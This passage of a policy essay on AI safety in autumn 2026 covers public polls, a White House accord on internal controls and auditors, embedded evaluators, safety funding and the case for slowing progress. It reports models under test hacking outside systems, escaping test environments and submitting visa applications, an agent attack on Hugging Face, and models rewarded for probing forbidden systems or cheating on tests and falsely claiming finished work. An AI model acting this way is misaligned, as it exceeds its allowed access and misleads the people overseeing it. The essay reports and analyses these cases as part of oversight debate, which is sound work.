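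The public was already uneasy. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published on 8 October, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast".

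The 73 per cent is 12 points higher than the 61 per cent who in 2023 thought AI threatened humanity's future, but the questions were too different to show that fear had grown. A person can be somewhat concerned that something could happen without believing that it threatens anyone now. The question about speed was broader still, since someone may want slower progress because of jobs or schools. These polls show that concern was widespread after the attack, but not how much of it came from the attack, the warnings or earlier unease.

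People can also be concerned about AI but care more about other issues. As recently as the spring, voters ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues. Campaigners tried to turn the concern into political pressure with Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. In October, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) announced the movement's launch.

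### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* notes that calls for tighter guardrails were mounting at the time. Trump had resisted new safety rules, so pressure of some kind probably helped produce even a voluntary agreement.

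*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four commitments the companies made. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that a model will hack into systems it was not meant to enter. An internal team should check that the controls work and that problems are fixed. An outside auditor should check them too, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved. The clause on hacking is a direct response to real failures, since three of the companies had recently disclosed incidents in which models under test got into outside systems or reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of unauthorised access.

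The government added some pressure in October. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the State Department said an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, and that this prompted the first action of the White House's new AI task force. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

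The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published the dates below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, with SpaceX now in xAI's place.

| Commitment | Deadline | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards will be |
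| Internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | Its size and budget |
| Outside auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | When the audit must finish |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether it will meet in time |

None of the four commitments sets aside money, staff or compute for alignment research. The commitments may still create some technical safety work, because a company that promises to monitor alignment during training needs people who can measure it. But a company could meet that promise with its existing methods, even if they are weak. The EU's code of practice is more demanding on this point, since its signatories accept that they will often have to keep up with the state of the art.

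The audits will be hard for outsiders to check. Each company hires its own auditor, and the commitments require the findings to go to the board, but not to the government or the public. The auditors may also start work a month before the minimum standards exist. If a company's own rules are lax, an auditor's confirmation that it follows them will not mean much.

The nuclear industry made a similar arrangement work after Three Mile Island. INPO had no legal powers either, but it reviews every plant itself and a regulator backs it. The AI companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and these meetings might grow into something like INPO, but in December the companies had no common inspector and no regulator to back one. California could fine them only for breaking promises they wrote into their SB 53 frameworks.

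Basu describes the accord as industry self-regulation, and Trump called it "morally binding" while telling companies to police themselves. Its signatories disagreed about whether more should follow. Amodei called it "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's adviser, celebrated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. The accord mentions that laws may eventually make sense. It could help bring them about by giving legislators a list of practices companies already follow, or it could reduce pressure for them by making the problem look solved. Nobody could tell which it would do in early December, before the first deadline had passed.

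### Evaluators inside the companies

The first step in Amodei's September plan was closer supervision than the accord later called for. Every leading company would give a team of outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, roughly the access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

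The attack on Hugging Face shows why access during training matters. The model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The voluntary tests in Trump's June order take place in the weeks before a release, so they would not have covered it. An evaluator working inside the company in late May might have heard about the agents' messages from the team that spotted them, and would have had less reason than a busy manager to let the matter drop. But the evaluator might also have failed to grasp the messages' importance, as OpenAI's own staff did.

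Evaluators can also lose their independence, because they work beside the people they are judging and the company can end a voluntary arrangement. Amodei wanted governments to require such arrangements of every leading company, which would stop companies from ending them but would not address the evaluators' closeness to the staff. The accord covers six companies, whereas Anthropic's commitment covered one. But an outside auditor need not have anything like an employee's access, so Amodei was generous when he wrote in November that the accord advocated "similar steps".

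The rest of the September plan depended on other people. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. The United States and its allies would then seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it could be verified. By November the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline wouldn't oblige either country to slow down.

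In the November essay, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the development of the most capable models. He had already wanted compulsory testing in mid-2026, so the main additions were the embedded evaluators and the speed limits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed their own bill. By early December, Congress had enacted neither proposal, and the most important American commitments were still voluntary.

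### What reached the researchers

By December, the clearest gains for technical safety work were inside the companies. OpenAI moved staff and compute to safety work, and Anthropic promised to redouble its efforts on safety and alignment. Neither gave figures that would allow a comparison with earlier levels. The British government, which had funded AI safety work since 2023, committed a new £120 million, the largest public commitment of the autumn with a stated amount.

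OpenAI's pause probably also raised safety's share of spending, because moving engineers from improving models to making them safer increases spending on safety but not total spending. If a laboratory that spends 5 on safety and 95 on everything else moves 5 of the 95 to safety, safety's share doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. The gain lasts only as long as the engineers stay on safety work, and OpenAI has not said how many moved or for how long.

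Meanwhile, funding for AI development kept growing. In late September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Spending 1 per cent of that $30 billion on alignment would provide $300 million, more than twice what Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave away in 2025. Sam Altman postponed selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which would spare it some pressure from public shareholders. But the delay does not itself fund safety research, and private investors also expect a return.

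OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and David Robinson resigned. Both events hurt the field's reputation, though not necessarily its work. Roughly 600 people did technical safety research in 2025, so three is a small share, and the company may have dismissed them for reasons unrelated to safety. The dismissals could still do wider harm if they made other researchers less willing to report problems, and OpenAI had just seen the damage that results when one team's warning does not reach the people in charge.

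Political support was limited as well. Trump dismissed fears of human extinction, and on the day of the accord he vowed not to "stifle" AI. He had reasons to resist regulation long before the autumn, so his attitude is weak evidence that the new warnings provoked a backlash. But it may explain why the warnings led to an accord rather than a law.

A lawsuit was more clearly a response to the warnings. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They claimed that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from jointly holding back a product, and paying customers do lose something if a chatbot improves more slowly. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought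 safety work did not have to wait for one. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the conversations that a joint slowdown would require. Embedded evaluators avoid most of this difficulty because a company can invite them in on its own.

### Marketing and distraction

Some people thought the companies were advertising. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's July announcement was plainly public relations first and an apology second. An AI company that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and investors may give more weight to the power than to the danger. Basu notes that Anthropic's draft share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a value above $2 trillion.

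A prospectus is a poor test of sincerity, because companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A better test is what a company gives up. OpenAI delayed its largest training run and published evidence of its own mistakes, and Hugging Face had gone to the police before anyone at OpenAI had written an announcement. These actions don't fit a stunt. Hutchins may well be right about the tone of the first statement, since a company can describe a real accident in flattering terms. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by contrast, argued that few people seemed ready to admit what the attack implied. Its columnist discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic.

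Amodei's interests are also a reason for some suspicion. He argues that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work without losing their commercial advantage, which would appeal to a company near the front. But he had committed Anthropic to outside evaluators, who could find things that embarrass it, before its competitors agreed to anything.

The other common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing, gets some support from the accord. Its list of dangers includes hacking and biological and chemical threats, but its four commitments do not mention lost jobs or the effects of chatbots on children. People worried mainly about a child's attachment to a chatbot gained little from the events of that autumn. The people who defined the problem at Asilomar also left out much of what worried everyone else.

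Yet the attack on Hugging Face was a present harm, and it came from an ordinary fault. A model that cheats on an impossible test may also claim to have finished a customer's work when it has not. Training it to stop and admit failure would help in both cases. Showing that the warnings crowded out work on present harms would require evidence that they caused a budget to shrink or a team to change subject. The staff OpenAI is known to have moved came from frontier research, so in that case safety work took people away from making models more capable.

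### Is slowing down more useful than it was in 2023?

Amodei did not support a pause in 2023, because he could not see what researchers would do with the time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he writes, was like doing experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology. He considers the models of 2026 a "gold mine" by comparison. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two to work on alignment before models became critically dangerous.

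This partly answers Belrose's objection that a pause would leave researchers with only old models to study. OpenAI's investigation is some evidence for Amodei's side. The company reviewed its records and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of its systems had become more common during one training run, and that the training had rewarded them. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack its surroundings in the same tests. Researchers made these findings by studying models that already existed, but could not have made them by studying GPT-4.

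A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that at the present pace models will become critically dangerous in two years, and that researchers need three years to develop adequate alignment methods. They will be a year late. Now suppose that companies halve the pace of progress, so that the danger arrives in four years. If alignment research continues at 90 per cent of its old speed, it will take

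3 / 0.9 ≈ 3.3 years

and finish in time. But if it depends so much on new models that it falls to 40 per cent of its old speed, it will take

3 / 0.4 = 7.5 years

and finish three and a half years late. In this example the slowdown works if alignment research keeps at least three-quarters of its speed. Belrose's argument implies that it would not, and Amodei's that it would. Companies could even speed it up by giving alignment researchers the staff and chips they are no longer using to build bigger models, as OpenAI did to some extent in August.

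Amodei's view of 2023 is open to question, because the Superalignment team had experiments it wanted to run that year and too few chips to run them. Extra time and compute would have been of some use. His argument could also be repeated indefinitely. Researchers will probably learn more from the models of 2028 than from those of 2026, and somebody could then describe today's models as the bacteria. He can reply that the danger is closer now, and that models have begun to misbehave in ways researchers can observe and try to correct. That is a good reason to slow down before models become more dangerous, but it depends on his forecast that they soon will.

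How companies would spend the time is less certain. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not be "an empty exercise", but the three steps of his September plan provide for supervision and agreements on speed, and none specifies how much compute or how many people a company must give to alignment. The American pause on pathogen research had the same gap. OpenAI used its shorter pause better, perhaps because the accident had left it with a list of specific faults to repair.
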